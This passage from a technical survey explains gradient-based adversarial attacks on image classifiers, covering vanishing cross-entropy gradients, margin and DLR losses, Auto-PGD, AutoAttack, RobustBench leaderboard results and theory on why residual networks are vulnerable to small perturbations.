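When the model is very confident, $1-p_y$ and all the other $p_j$ are tiny. The sign step would cope with that in exact arithmetic, but computers usually store these values as 32-bit floating-point numbers, which have about seven significant decimal digits and a normal range that ends near $1.2 \times 10^{-38}$. With two classes, the effect depends only on the margin:

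| Margin | Probability of the wrong class | Effect in 32-bit arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $6.7 \times 10^{-3}$ | Both terms of the gradient survive |
| 20 | $2.1 \times 10^{-9}$ | $p_y$ rounds to 1, and the term with $\nabla_x z_y$ disappears |
| 97.8 | $3.4 \times 10^{-43}$ | The other term can become zero as well |

At a margin of 20, half of the gradient is missing, a problem that begins at a margin of about 17. The attack still computes how to raise the wrong class's logit, but not how to lower the true class's logit, and the sign of the remaining gradient may be wrong for some pixels. At a margin of 97.8, the wrong class's probability is below the normal range of the 32-bit format. The format can still store it as a less precise "subnormal" number, but some hardware and software replace such numbers with zero. The whole gradient is then zero, and PGD does not change its current input.

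The last margin comes from a real network, the small residual network ResNet-20. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained it and five other kinds of classifier to decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a US ballot paper. For one image, ResNet-20's logits were 49.218 and −48.582, and the researchers report the probability of the wrong class as exactly zero. A similar image with logits of 18.516 and −18.059 still gave a usable gradient.

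They then ran 20 steps of PGD with a budget of 0.031 on 500 marked and 500 blank bubbles. On the ResNet-20 trained only on clearly filled or empty bubbles, the first gradient was exactly zero for all 1,000 images. A linear classifier trained on the same data had no zero gradients. A random start does not reliably fix the problem, because the gradient can also be zero at the new point.

These networks had no defence against attack, and Mahmood and colleagues believe they were the first to observe zero gradients in such classifiers. In 2013, Biggio and colleagues had seen a similar effect in malware detectors, whose almost flat outputs stopped the attack's search, though the gradients were tiny rather than exactly zero. In both cases the task was easy enough for a network to become extremely confident.

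Croce and Hein showed that the scale of the logits alone can make a gradient attack fail. They divided the logits of a published CIFAR-10 defence by 10, 100 or 1,000 before computing the loss. This leaves the classifier's predictions unchanged, because the largest logit stays the largest. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD was ineffective. After division, the same attack gave a much lower robust accuracy.

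### Losses that use the logits directly

One remedy is to leave out the softmax. The Carlini-Wagner (CW) loss, which Carlini and Wagner published in 2017, is the negative of the margin:

$$\mathrm{CW}(x,y) = -z_y + \max_{i\neq y} z_i = -M(x)$$

It is positive exactly when the model errs, so raising it is the same as pursuing the attacker's goal. Croce and Hein proposed a second loss, the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR), which divides the margin by another gap between logits:

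$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = -\,\frac{M(x)}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

Here $z_{\pi_1}$ is the largest logit and $z_{\pi_3}$ the third largest. For a correctly classified image the DLR loss lies between −1 and 0. Take a three-class model whose first class is the true one:

| Logits | Cross-entropy | CW | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 3, 1) | 0.143 | −2 | −0.5 |
| (105, 103, 101): 100 added to each | 0.143 | −2 | −0.5 |
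| (250, 150, 50): each multiplied by 50 | $3.7 \times 10^{-44}$ | −100 | −0.5 |

Adding the same number to every logit changes none of the three losses. Multiplying the logits by a large factor makes the cross-entropy gradient vanish. The CW gradient is multiplied by the same factor, so its sign stays the same. A sign step therefore still works unless the factor is so extreme that the gradient falls outside the range of the number format. The DLR loss does not change, because the factor cancels between its numerator and denominator.

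DLR needs at least three classes, and a ballot bubble has only two. Mahmood and colleagues therefore kept only the numerator, which is the CW loss again. They compared it with cross-entropy in Auto-PGD, an improved version of PGD explained below. These are the robust accuracies of ResNet-20, in per cent, on 500 marked and 500 blank bubbles:

| Training data and loss | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
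|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear bubbles, cross-entropy | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Clear bubbles, margin | 100 | 100 | 99.5 | 92.1 | 50.0 | 0 |
| With doubtful marks, cross-entropy | 16.8 | 30.4 | 64.7 | 64.7 | 64.5 | 64.4 |
| With doubtful marks, margin | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A budget of 255/255 lets the attacker replace a marked bubble with a blank one, so 100% robust accuracy at that budget must mean that the attack has failed. Robust accuracy in the third row also rises with the budget, which is impossible under a good attack. The network trained on doubtful marks had no robustness, but the cross-entropy attack did not reveal this. On the other network, the margin loss also found no errors at 4/255 or 8/255, so cross-entropy missed nothing at those small budgets.

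Switching from cross-entropy to CW loss made PGD much stronger on only one of the 15 CIFAR-10 models that Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*. They ran the same 100-step attack with different losses and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. All 15 models were residual networks (13 WideResNets and two ResNet-18s). The one with the large gap was a ResNet-18 from a defence called neural level sets, which had a robust accuracy of 79.12% with cross-entropy, 45.10% with DLR and 40.07% with CW. On 11 other models, CW was stronger than cross-entropy by only 0.8 to 2.7 points, and on the remaining three it was slightly weaker.

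Yu and colleagues prefer to repair cross-entropy. They divide the logits by the gap between the two largest, treat that gap as a constant when computing the gradient, and multiply by a factor $T$:

$$L\!\left(\frac{T\,z}{z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_2}},\; y\right)$$

The two largest logits then always differ by $T$, however confident the model is. An earlier version used $T=1$, and the 2025 version recomputes the best $T$ at every step. Recomputing $T$ gained at most 0.19 points on the 15 models, so nearly all the improvement comes from the division itself. With the division, a 100-step attack came within 0.4 points of the lowest known robust accuracy on 14 of the models. The exception, a WideResNet-28-10 trained with a method called MMA, stayed at 47.05%, although stronger attacks had reached 39.76%. Attacks therefore also fail for reasons other than rounding errors.

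For another MMA-trained model, Croce and Hein found that choosing a target helps. Their targeted DLR loss for a class $t$ is

$$-\,\frac{z_y - z_t}{z_{\pi_1} - (z_{\pi_3}+z_{\pi_4})/2}$$

An untargeted attack follows whichever wrong class is currently closest, which may not be the easiest to reach. The targeted version tries the nine highest-scoring wrong classes in turn. On the MMA model, this lowered robust accuracy from 50.26% to 41.74%. The targeted version gave lower robust accuracy than the untargeted version in 35 of 36 comparisons on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, but usually gave higher robust accuracy on MNIST.

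### Auto-PGD: when to shorten the step

A fixed step is either too short to explore the allowed set quickly or too long to settle on a maximum. Auto-PGD, which Croce and Hein introduced with the DLR loss, begins with long steps and shortens them when progress slows. Its user chooses only the number of steps. For an ℓ∞ budget, each update has two parts:

$$u^{(k+1)} = \Pi\big(x^{(k)} + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^{(k)}))\big)$$

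$$x^{(k+1)} = \Pi\big(x^{(k)} + 0.75\,(u^{(k+1)} - x^{(k)}) + 0.25\,(x^{(k)} - x^{(k-1)})\big)$$

The point $u^{(k+1)}$ is where ordinary PGD would go with step size $\eta$. Auto-PGD moves three quarters of the way there and adds a quarter of its previous movement as a momentum term. If the attack has just reversed direction, this term partly cancels the new step and damps the oscillation.

The first step size is $2\varepsilon$, the full width of the allowed box. In a run of 100 steps, the algorithm checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step if either of these conditions holds:

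- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss.
- The best loss has not improved since the last check, and the step size was not halved at that check.

After halving the step size, Auto-PGD returns to the best point so far. In the two-pixel example, PGD ended up alternating between two points, so only every second step raised the loss. This would meet the first condition, so Auto-PGD would halve the step size and continue from the better point.

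Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD (three step sizes, each with and without momentum) on 43 models. Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 models with the cross-entropy loss, 37 with CW and 35 with DLR. Most of the cases where it did worse involved defences that hide their gradients, against which an unusually long fixed step worked best.

The average robust accuracies show how much each change contributes:

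| Attack | Cross-entropy | CW | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with momentum, step size $\varepsilon/4$ | 54.84% | 50.42% | 50.47% |
| Auto-PGD | 54.00% | 49.46% | 48.53% |

Changing the step rule gained one or two points, while replacing the cross-entropy loss gained four or five. Much of the larger gain came from a few models on which cross-entropy fails almost completely. DLR was the safer of the two logit losses, because CW was up to 21 points worse on individual models and never more than 5 points better.

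### AutoAttack and the re-test of published defences

No single attack worked everywhere, so Croce and Hein combined four with fixed settings and called the set AutoAttack:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, for 100 steps.
- Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss, for 100 steps against each of nine classes.
- FAB, a white-box attack that looks for the smallest change that causes an error, also with nine target classes.
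- Square Attack, a random search that uses only the model's scores and no gradients, with 5,000 queries.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. The share of robust images can therefore be lower than it would be under any single attack, because different attacks succeed on different images.

They ran it on 49 deterministic models from recent papers. Robust accuracy was lower than the published figure for 48 of them, by more than 10 points for 13 and by more than 30 for eight. For the other model it was 0.03 points higher, and the original evaluation of that model had used 180 restarts of 200 steps. They also tested nine cases with randomised defences, averaging 20 gradients at each point. Robust accuracy was below the published figure in all nine, by more than 10 points in seven.

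Four CIFAR-10 results, given as percentages at a budget of about 8/255, show why the mixture matters. The first is for the network of Mądry and colleagues, and the others are for defences that groups led by Pang, Chan and Xiao published in 2020.

| Model | Published | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 47.04 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
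| Pang | 31.4 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |
| Chan | 15.5 | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 | 0.26 |
| Xiao | 52.4 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |

On Pang's model, the cross-entropy attack left 89.48% of the images correctly classified, while the targeted DLR attack left none. On Xiao's model, FAB found no errors, and Square Attack, a gradient-free search, did best. The targeted DLR attack was the most reliable of the four, never more than 12 points behind the best one. But Square Attack was the strongest on MNIST, which is consistent with PGD's trouble with the thresholding network there.

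The most robust models all used some form of adversarial training, but several defences with better published results than Mądry and colleagues' network turned out to be less robust. Croce and Hein offered AutoAttack as a minimum test, and Yu and colleagues note that it still overestimates the robustness of some defences that combine several networks.

### Stopping an attack that goes in circles

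An attack can also waste most of its computation. PGD with a fixed step size and no momentum is deterministic once it has started, so if it returns to an earlier point, it repeats the same path forever. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) uses this fact to end attacks early. Its method stores a hash, or short numerical fingerprint, of every change to the input it has tried, and stops when the model errs or a hash recurs.

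In tests on 12 adversarially robust models with up to 1,000 steps per image, robust accuracy was identical with and without the rule. The rule saved about 90% of the steps on four of the five ImageNet models and 96% on two CIFAR-100 models, but less than 2% on two others. All the observed cycles lay on the boundary of the allowed box, and many alternated between just two points, as in the two-pixel example.

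A cycle proves that continuing the same run will find nothing new, but another starting point or another loss may still succeed. Doldo and colleagues used the steps saved by stopping at cycles for random restarts on seven CIFAR models, which lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.34 points. This small drop is consistent with the original restart experiment, in which the losses were close together.

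Their claim that plain PGD often beats Auto-PGD is less convincing. On one WideResNet-28-10, they report a robust accuracy of 69.35% under Auto-PGD and 62.02% under PGD. Croce and Hein obtained 61.74% with Auto-PGD on the same model and the same loss, and Yu and colleagues obtained 61.60% with their own version of PGD. The 69.35% figure is so far from the others that a problem in that run seems more likely than a weakness in Auto-PGD.

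### What the path of an attack reveals

The steps of an attack might reveal when its final accuracy is misleading. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* recorded complete PGD runs on 3,000 correctly classified pictures of clothing for each of three small networks. One network had standard training, and the other two had adversarial training with budgets of 0.1 and 0.2.

The study concludes that loss curves do not reliably show how robust a model is, because the two adversarially trained networks had similar curves, ending at averages of 0.388 and 0.440, but very different robust accuracies of 8.35% and 68.24%. But the curves come from attacks with a budget of 0.1, and those accuracies from attacks with a budget of 0.2. At 0.1 the networks had robust accuracies of 72.98% and 75.26%, so one would expect similar curves.

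Gradient directions show more clearly that two models with nearly equal robust accuracy at that budget can behave very differently under attack. At the first step, the average cosine similarity between successive gradients, which is 1 when they point the same way, was 0.758 for one network and 0.198 for the other. In the study, the number of steps before the first error separated the models most clearly. This is partly true by definition, since the images that survive every step are the ones that count towards robust accuracy. The networks had only two convolutional layers and no skip connections, so the results may not apply to residual networks.

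### Which settings matter most

The choice of loss can cause by far the largest error in measured robustness. On most adversarially trained models, attacks using cross-entropy overestimate robust accuracy by only a few points, but they made Pang's model appear robust when its robust accuracy was zero. The margin loss is not always better. On their CIFAR-10 network, Mądry and colleagues measured 46.8% accuracy with 30 steps using the margin loss and 45.8% with 20 steps using cross-entropy, so it makes sense to run both.

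Adding steps strengthens an attack mainly when it has few to begin with. The same network had a robust accuracy of 50.0% against seven steps, over four percentage points higher than against 20. Doldo and colleagues found that half of the images that fooled an undefended ResNet-50 needed no more than three steps, and the median was also two or three on the robust models. A minority of images need hundreds of steps, but extra steps help little if the loss has stopped rising.

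In Croce and Hein's comparison, the most successful fixed step size was $\varepsilon/4$, though $2\varepsilon$ was sometimes needed against defences that hide their gradients.

Restarts usually help least, with exceptions such as the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, where using 20 starts instead of one lowered robust accuracy by almost three percentage points. On the WideResNet-28-10 tested by Doldo and colleagues, PGD with cross-entropy left 62.01% of the images correctly classified after 1,000 steps. The targeted DLR attack left 59.54% after a total of 900 steps, divided among nine target classes.

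## Measured accuracy of residual networks under attack

A network's design and training both affect its robust accuracy. One can separate the two effects by training the same network in different ways and attacking each version. Mądry and colleagues did this in 2017 with two residual networks for CIFAR-10, an ordinary one and one with ten times as many channels.

### One network, three kinds of training

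They trained each network on unmodified images, on FGSM examples or on PGD examples, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The wide network had these accuracies on test images:

| Training | Unmodified images | Under FGSM | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| On FGSM examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| On PGD examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

With standard training, the network still classifies about a third of the images correctly after one FGSM step. Nearly all of this apparent robustness disappears under PGD, because FGSM is a weaker attack.

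In the second row, the network is more accurate on attacked images than on unmodified ones. A competent attacker could always leave the image alone, so accuracy under attack should never exceed clean accuracy. It does here because FGSM produces a very narrow range of changes, and the network overfits to them. FGSM also uses the true label to choose its step, so the change can reveal the label, an effect known as label leaking. The network has no robustness against PGD. Someone who tested only with FGSM would rank this network first of the three, although it is the worst of them under PGD. Mądry and colleagues add that FGSM is a reasonable training attack when the perturbation budget is small, because the loss is then often close enough to linear for FGSM and PGD to find similar examples.

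PGD training lowered the network's clean accuracy by 7.9 points and raised its accuracy under PGD by 42.3 points. The attack was considerably more effective when the attacker knew the weights. Seven steps of PGD on the network itself left 50.0% of the images correctly classified, while examples made on an independently trained copy left 64.2%. Examples made on a copy with standard training had almost no effect, leaving 86.0% correctly classified.

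After PGD training, the narrow network reached 43.7% accuracy under PGD, only 2.1 points below the wide one. Width made a much larger difference on the training images, where the average loss under attack fell from 1.11 to 0.0218. An error requires a loss of at least 0.69, so the wide network made errors on at most about 3% of the training images, whereas the same kind of attack caused errors on half of the test images. The wide network had learned to resist PGD on the 50,000 training images, and most of the remaining difficulty was in generalizing to new ones. A shortage of training data could well explain this.

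### How RobustBench tests and admits models

Comparing results across papers is harder, because each group tends to choose its own attack. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) addresses this with a public leaderboard whose maintainers run AutoAttack on every submitted model. AutoAttack runs its four attacks in sequence, each only on the images that the model still classifies correctly after the earlier attacks. The ℓ∞ budget is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, and 4/255 for ImageNet.

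The leaderboard records upper bounds on robust accuracy. Other methods prove lower bounds, but Croce and colleagues left them out because these bounds are often far too low, especially for models that were not trained to be verified this way.

A model can enter the leaderboard only if its gradients with respect to the input are generally non-zero, it always gives the same output for the same input, and it does not solve an optimisation problem while classifying. Defences that break these rules often make gradient attacks harder without making the model much more robust, and no standard test works reliably on all of them. The maintainers acknowledge that the rules may bias the leaderboard, and they promised to relax them if reliable tests appeared.

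New defences can also become adapted to a fixed test. The leaderboard therefore has a second column for the lowest accuracy that any attack has achieved, and it flags models on which AutoAttack may be unreliable. MeanSparse, which adds a component to the leading network after training, scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would put it first. An attack that replaces the added component when computing gradients lowers this to 73.10%, and MeanSparse drops to second place. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) ranks models by AutoAttack alone and so still puts MeanSparse first.

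### The leaderboards in 2026

These are some of the 99 entries for CIFAR-10 that RobustBench listed on 2 April 2026. Robust accuracy is the lowest known value.

| Rank | Architecture | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | WideResNet-94-16 | Adversarial, 300 million synthetic images | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| 5 | WideResNet-70-16 | Adversarial, 50 million synthetic images | 93.25% | 70.69% |
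| 9 | WideResNet-28-10 | Adversarial, 20 million synthetic images | 92.16% | 67.73% |
| 44 | XCiT-L12, a transformer | Adversarial | 91.73% | 57.58% |
| 79 | WideResNet-34-10 | Adversarial, by Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 99 | WideResNet-28-10 | Standard | 94.78% | 0.0% |

The best robust accuracy is thus almost 30 percentage points above that of Mądry and colleagues' model, but an attacker can still cause an error on more than a quarter of the test images. Four published defences also score below 2%.

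Across the 98 defended CIFAR-10 models in Bunzel's survey, robust accuracy averages 53.44% and clean accuracy 87.49%. For 41 of them, Bunzel found a published accuracy for the same architecture with standard training. The robust versions were 7.92 points less accurate on unmodified images, almost the same loss that Mądry and colleagues saw in their wide network. The leading model's clean accuracy is only 1.1 points below that of the standard WideResNet-28-10, but this comparison understates the loss from robust training because the leading model is much larger and was trained on far more images.

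On ImageNet, the 30 models in the survey average 73.12% clean accuracy and 46.69% robust accuracy. The robust accuracy is not directly comparable with the CIFAR-10 figure, because ImageNet's higher resolution and 1,000 classes make the task harder, while the perturbation budget is only half as large.

The top entries on ImageNet are based on transformers, not residual networks, as Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) point out in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and computes each patch's representation using all the others. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports that a very large transformer, ViT-g, raised the previous ℓ∞ record on ImageNet by 11.4 points. It was trained on DataComp-1B, a web-scale collection of images, so its design was not its only advantage. On CIFAR-100,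 a WideResNet-70-16 was still first in April 2026, with a robust accuracy of just 42.66% according to RobustBench.

### How far scaling could take the leading model

The top network in the CIFAR-10 table comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. To find out whether adversarial training has simply been too small in scale, they trained WideResNets with 6 to 316 million weights on datasets of different sizes and qualities, in more than 200 runs. They added up to 100 million generated images per image generator to the CIFAR-10 training images.

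Each training step costs about nine times as much computation as in standard training, mainly because every image needs ten steps of PGD first. The measure of image quality was FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is zero when they match. For a network with $N$ weights and $D$ training images of perfect quality, the fitted loss is

$$L(N, D) = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48$$

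This loss combines the results on unmodified and attacked test images. The first two terms shrink slowly as the network and the dataset grow. Halving the first term takes about 18 times as many weights, and halving the second takes about 20 times as many images. Training compute is proportional to $N \times D$, so halving both terms takes about 370 times as much compute.

The last term, 0.48, remains however large $N$ and $D$ become. To turn a loss into an accuracy, Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a straight line to their results:

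$$\text{robust accuracy} \approx 1.2575 - 0.7496\,L$$

With $L = 0.48$, this gives 0.898, hence their predicted ceiling of about 90%. These figures are for accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack with the CW loss, which is usually about one point higher than accuracy under AutoAttack. For one of their better generators, with an FID of 1.76, the last term is 0.56 instead of 0.48, and the same line gives a ceiling of about 84%. The method would therefore stay well short of 90% without better synthetic images, even with unlimited computation.

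The fit indicated that the previous leader, a WideResNet-70-16 with 267 million weights, was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. With the same training budget, a WideResNet-82-8 with 79 million weights, trained on more data, reached 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the older model. Another network, trained only on synthetic images, reached 71.7%.

The paper's best result came from a WideResNet-94-16 with 366 million weights, trained on 500 million samples. The samples included one real CIFAR-10 image for every seven synthetic ones, which were drawn from 300 million different images, some used more than once. Training took more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations. Human-level accuracy would take an estimated $10^{30}$ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest graphics processors available in 2024.

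The ceiling is extrapolated far beyond the data. It assumes perfect synthetic images, although the best generator in the study had an FID of 1.65, and it relies on a straight line fitted to much lower accuracies. It also describes one kind of network under one training method. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that progress will need better algorithms and architectures. The finding that extra computation brings slow gains is more secure, since the formula correctly predicted the losses of networks trained on two datasets not used in the fit.

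### Images that people also misclassify

The leading model misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team classified the altered versions of these images. They were right about 64% of the time on average, and each did at least 21% worse than on the unmodified versions. GPT-4 was right 44% of the time.

If people classified the other 7,371 altered images perfectly, their average accuracy over the whole test set would be 90.46%. This is close to the predicted ceiling, and Bartoldson and colleagues treat the agreement as support for the prediction. But the figure depends on that generous assumption, on three people who knew the dataset, and on one network. The attack also targeted the network rather than the human viewers, so 90.46% does not measure human robustness in the way the leaderboard measures a network's robustness.

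The study gives stronger evidence that some of the test images are unfair. It classed 727 of them as invalid because the altered image no longer clearly showed an object of the original class. In 39% of these, the network and most of the human viewers gave the same wrong answer. RobustBench uses budgets that are supposed to preserve the true class, but for about 7% of the test set they seem not to when this model is attacked. Removing the invalid images raises the model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%, so the best residual network on the leaderboard still fails on about one in five of the images that people can recognise.

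### Why residual networks fill both ends of the table

The five lowest entries in the CIFAR-10 table are all residual networks, and the 43 highest are residual networks or combinations and variants of them. These rankings therefore do not show that the design is unusually fragile or unusually robust.

Both patterns largely reflect what researchers chose to test. Of the 99 entries, 94 use a residual network or a close variant, and the other five are three transformers, a DenseNet and a small five-layer network. Shuffling the results at random among the entries would put residual networks in all of the bottom five places about 77% of the time, and in all of the top ten about 58% of the time. The transformers also have skip connections, so the table contains very few networks without them.

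Because earlier defences used WideResNets, developers of a new defence have to use one too if they want a fair comparison. Wu and colleagues call WideResNet the model against which the field measures robust accuracy. Singh, Croce and Hein observed in 2023 that researchers had studied adversarial training well on small datasets and ResNets but had not explored it with ImageNet and newer architectures. The 94 entries are also not independent of each other. For example, MeanSparse appears twice, each time as an addition to another model on the list.

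When researchers put the same effort into a different design, the gap can close. Wu and colleagues trained a vision transformer on the same 50 million synthetic images as the fifth-ranked WideResNet-70-16. It reached 71.31% under AutoAttack, against 70.69% for the WideResNet. A larger transformer trained five times as long reached 74.97%. That would beat the current leader, although the paper compares it only with an older record of 71.07%. The larger model was not on the leaderboard in April 2026, so RobustBench had not yet independently checked the result. At equal training length, the two designs differed by 0.6 points, much less than the 3.7 points gained from a larger model and longer training.

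The leaderboard gives good evidence about the effect of training. It has 21 entries for the plain WideResNet-28-10, with robust accuracies from 0.0% to 67.73%. These networks have the same skip connections in the same places, so skip connections alone cannot cause a score of 0.0%. Data alone can have a large effect. Gowal and colleagues submitted two versions of a WideResNet-70-16 in 2020, and the one with extra training images scored 65.87%, compared with 57.14% for the other.

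Size also matters among residual networks. Rebuffi and colleagues trained four of them in 2021 with a million synthetic images each, and robust accuracy rose from 56.66% for an 18-layer network to 64.58% for a WideResNet-106-16. None of these comparisons includes a similar network without skip connections, so they cannot show whether removing the connections would raise or lower robust accuracy.

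The table is even less informative about networks with standard training, because it contains only one. Testing whether the residual design makes such networks more vulnerable would require training residual and non-residual networks of similar size on the same data and attacking both. A budget of 8/255 would probably be too large for this comparison. The standard WideResNet-28-10 scores 0.0%, as did all three residual networks that Mahmood and colleagues attacked with PGD, and a more vulnerable network could not score lower. A fair test would need to use smaller budgets or measure the smallest change that causes an error in each network.

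## What theory says about small changes in residual networks

Published benchmarks include too few networks without skip connections to isolate the effect of those connections, but networks with and without them can be compared in theory. Part of the explanation for residual networks' vulnerability applies to every image classifier, because all of them have many inputs.

### More pixels give the attacker more room

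The gain from a sign step is $\varepsilon$ times the ℓ1 norm of the gradient. If a typical gradient entry stayed the same size as images got larger, this gain would grow in proportion to the number of inputs $d$.

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, pointed out that it does not. A unit that adds up $d$ inputs usually starts training with random weights of variance $1/d$, which keeps the spread of its output constant. A typical weight is therefore about $1/\sqrt{d}$. For a single linear unit the gradient consists of the weights, so the sign step gains $\varepsilon \times d \times 1/\sqrt{d} = \varepsilon\sqrt{d}$. With $\varepsilon = 8/255$, this gives:

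| Image | Inputs $d$ | Typical weight | Gain from the sign step | Typical change from random signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 pixels | 3,072 | 0.018 | 1.7 | 0.031 |
| ImageNet, 224 × 224 pixels | 150,528 | 0.0026 | 12.2 | 0.031 |

At the same budget, the attacker gains seven times as much on the larger image, while random noise has the same effect on both images. An ℓ2 attack has the same square-root growth if its budget allows the same average change per pixel.

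Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved this growth for a wide class of untrained ReLU networks, including any sequence of convolutional layers. Within this class, how the layers were connected made almost no difference. If that is right, architecture cannot explain much of a network's vulnerability before training. In their experiments, the growth also persisted after both standard and PGD training, though strong regularisation weakened and eventually removed it.

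They also found much larger gradients on test images than on training images, and suggest that networks may behave roughly as they did before training when inputs are far from the training data. This fits the results for Mądry and colleagues' wide network, which resisted PGD on nearly all its training images but on fewer than half of the test images.

Other theorems attribute vulnerability to high-dimensional data rather than to the classifier. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues object that those theorems assume data spread over all the input dimensions. In real images, neighbouring pixels become more alike as the resolution rises, so a larger image should be easier to classify reliably.

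Their analysis also helps to explain why adversarial training works. For small $\varepsilon$, training on the average of the normal loss and the loss after an attack is the same as adding a penalty on the gradient:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(L(x) + L(x+\delta)\big) \approx L(x) + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\|\nabla_x L\|$$

Under an ℓ∞ attack the penalty uses the ℓ1 norm, which is exactly the quantity that determines the gain from a sign step.

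### Random networks that a single step can fool

An increase in loss does not always change the predicted class. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, proved that one gradient step does change it in a simple model with $k$ random hidden units:

$$f(x) = \frac{\pm\,\psi(w_1\cdot x)\,\pm\,\psi(w_2\cdot x)\,\pm\,\cdots\,\pm\,\psi(w_k\cdot x)}{\sqrt{k}}$$

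The sign of $f$ is the predicted class, and $\psi$ is the activation function. Each plus or minus is random, and the entries of the weight vectors $w_1, \dots, w_k$ are Gaussian with variance $1/d$. The input has length $\sqrt{d}$.

With high probability, the output and the length of its gradient are both of order 1. A step of constant length along or against the gradient should therefore flip the output's sign if the gradient hardly changes on the way. For a smooth activation function, the output's second derivative is of order $1/\sqrt{d}$, apart from logarithmic factors, so the network is almost linear over that distance. Relative to the input's length, the step is a constant times $1/\sqrt{d}$. With 3,072 inputs, $1/\sqrt{d}$ is about 1.8%.

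For smooth activation functions, the theorem covers widths up to nearly exponential in $d$. For ReLUs, the width must be at least of order $d\log^2 d$ and at most about $\exp(d^{0.24})$. The theorem is about very high dimensions. If the unspecified constants are set to 1, no width satisfies both ReLU conditions at $d = 3{,}072$. An earlier theorem by Daniely and Schacham covers ReLU networks with far fewer units than inputs, but uses many gradient steps instead of one.

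The model of Bubeck and colleagues has no residual blocks. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021) covers deeper random networks, but these also lack skip connections. Adding a skip connection would probably not remove the effect, because copying the input is linear and adds nothing to a block's second derivative. This is only a plausibility argument, because the copy also changes the size of the output and of the gradient, and a proof would have to track both through many blocks.

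Training matters more than this gap in the theory. Bubeck and colleagues see their result as supporting the view that adversarial examples exist because networks are too linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* disputed that view using trained networks. Bubeck and colleagues also note that some trained networks resist a single step but not several, and that explaining this mathematically remains a challenge. Their theorems show that a network can have adversarial examples without any flaw in its data or training, but not how vulnerable a trained ResNet is.

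### Two to the power of n paths

To see what skip connections change, suppose block $l$ computes $x_{l+1} = x_l + F_l(x_l)$. Let $A_l$ be the Jacobian of its branch $F_l$, meaning the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every input. The Jacobian of the whole block is $I + A_l$, where the identity matrix $I$ comes from the skip connection. For a stack of $n$ blocks, the chain rule gives

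$$J = (I + A_n)(I + A_{n-1})\cdots(I + A_1)$$

With two blocks, this multiplies out to $I + A_1 + A_2 + A_2A_1$. The terms correspond to the four paths through the stack: around both blocks, through the first only, through the second only, or through both. Each further block doubles the number of paths, so $n$ blocks have $2^n$. A plain stack has only the path through every block, $A_n \cdots A_1$. An attacker's gradient is the gradient at the top multiplied by the transpose of $J$, so in a residual network it is a sum over all $2^n$ paths.

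The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which it can enlarge the distance between two inputs. If the branch of block $l$ has the constant $L_l$, the triangle inequality gives

$$\|x + F_l(x) - y - F_l(y)\| \le (1 + L_l)\,\|x - y\|$$

and therefore

$$\text{residual stack: } \mathrm{Lip} \le \prod_{l=1}^{n}(1+L_l), \qquad \text{plain stack: } \mathrm{Lip} \le \prod_{l=1}^{n}L_l$$

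Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, extend this to any network without loops. Their bound multiplies the constants along each path from input to output and adds up the products. They warn that this bound can be very loose, and recommend splitting a network into blocks and multiplying the blocks' bounds. For a chain of residual blocks, the two methods give the same number because expanding the product gives the sum over paths.

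A residual network with 16 blocks has 65,536 paths. If $L_l = 0.5$ for every block, the residual bound is $1.5^{16} \approx 657$, and the plain bound is $0.5^{16} \approx 0.000015$, about 43 million times smaller. Paths through three to eight branches account for 89% of the residual bound. The single path through all 16 branches contributes 0.000015, equal to the plain bound.

### Why a large bound does not prove vulnerability

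The figure of 657 is an upper limit, and the true enlargement may be far smaller. It depends on whether the branches reinforce the skip path or work against it. Here are three residual stacks whose branches all have the constant 0.5:

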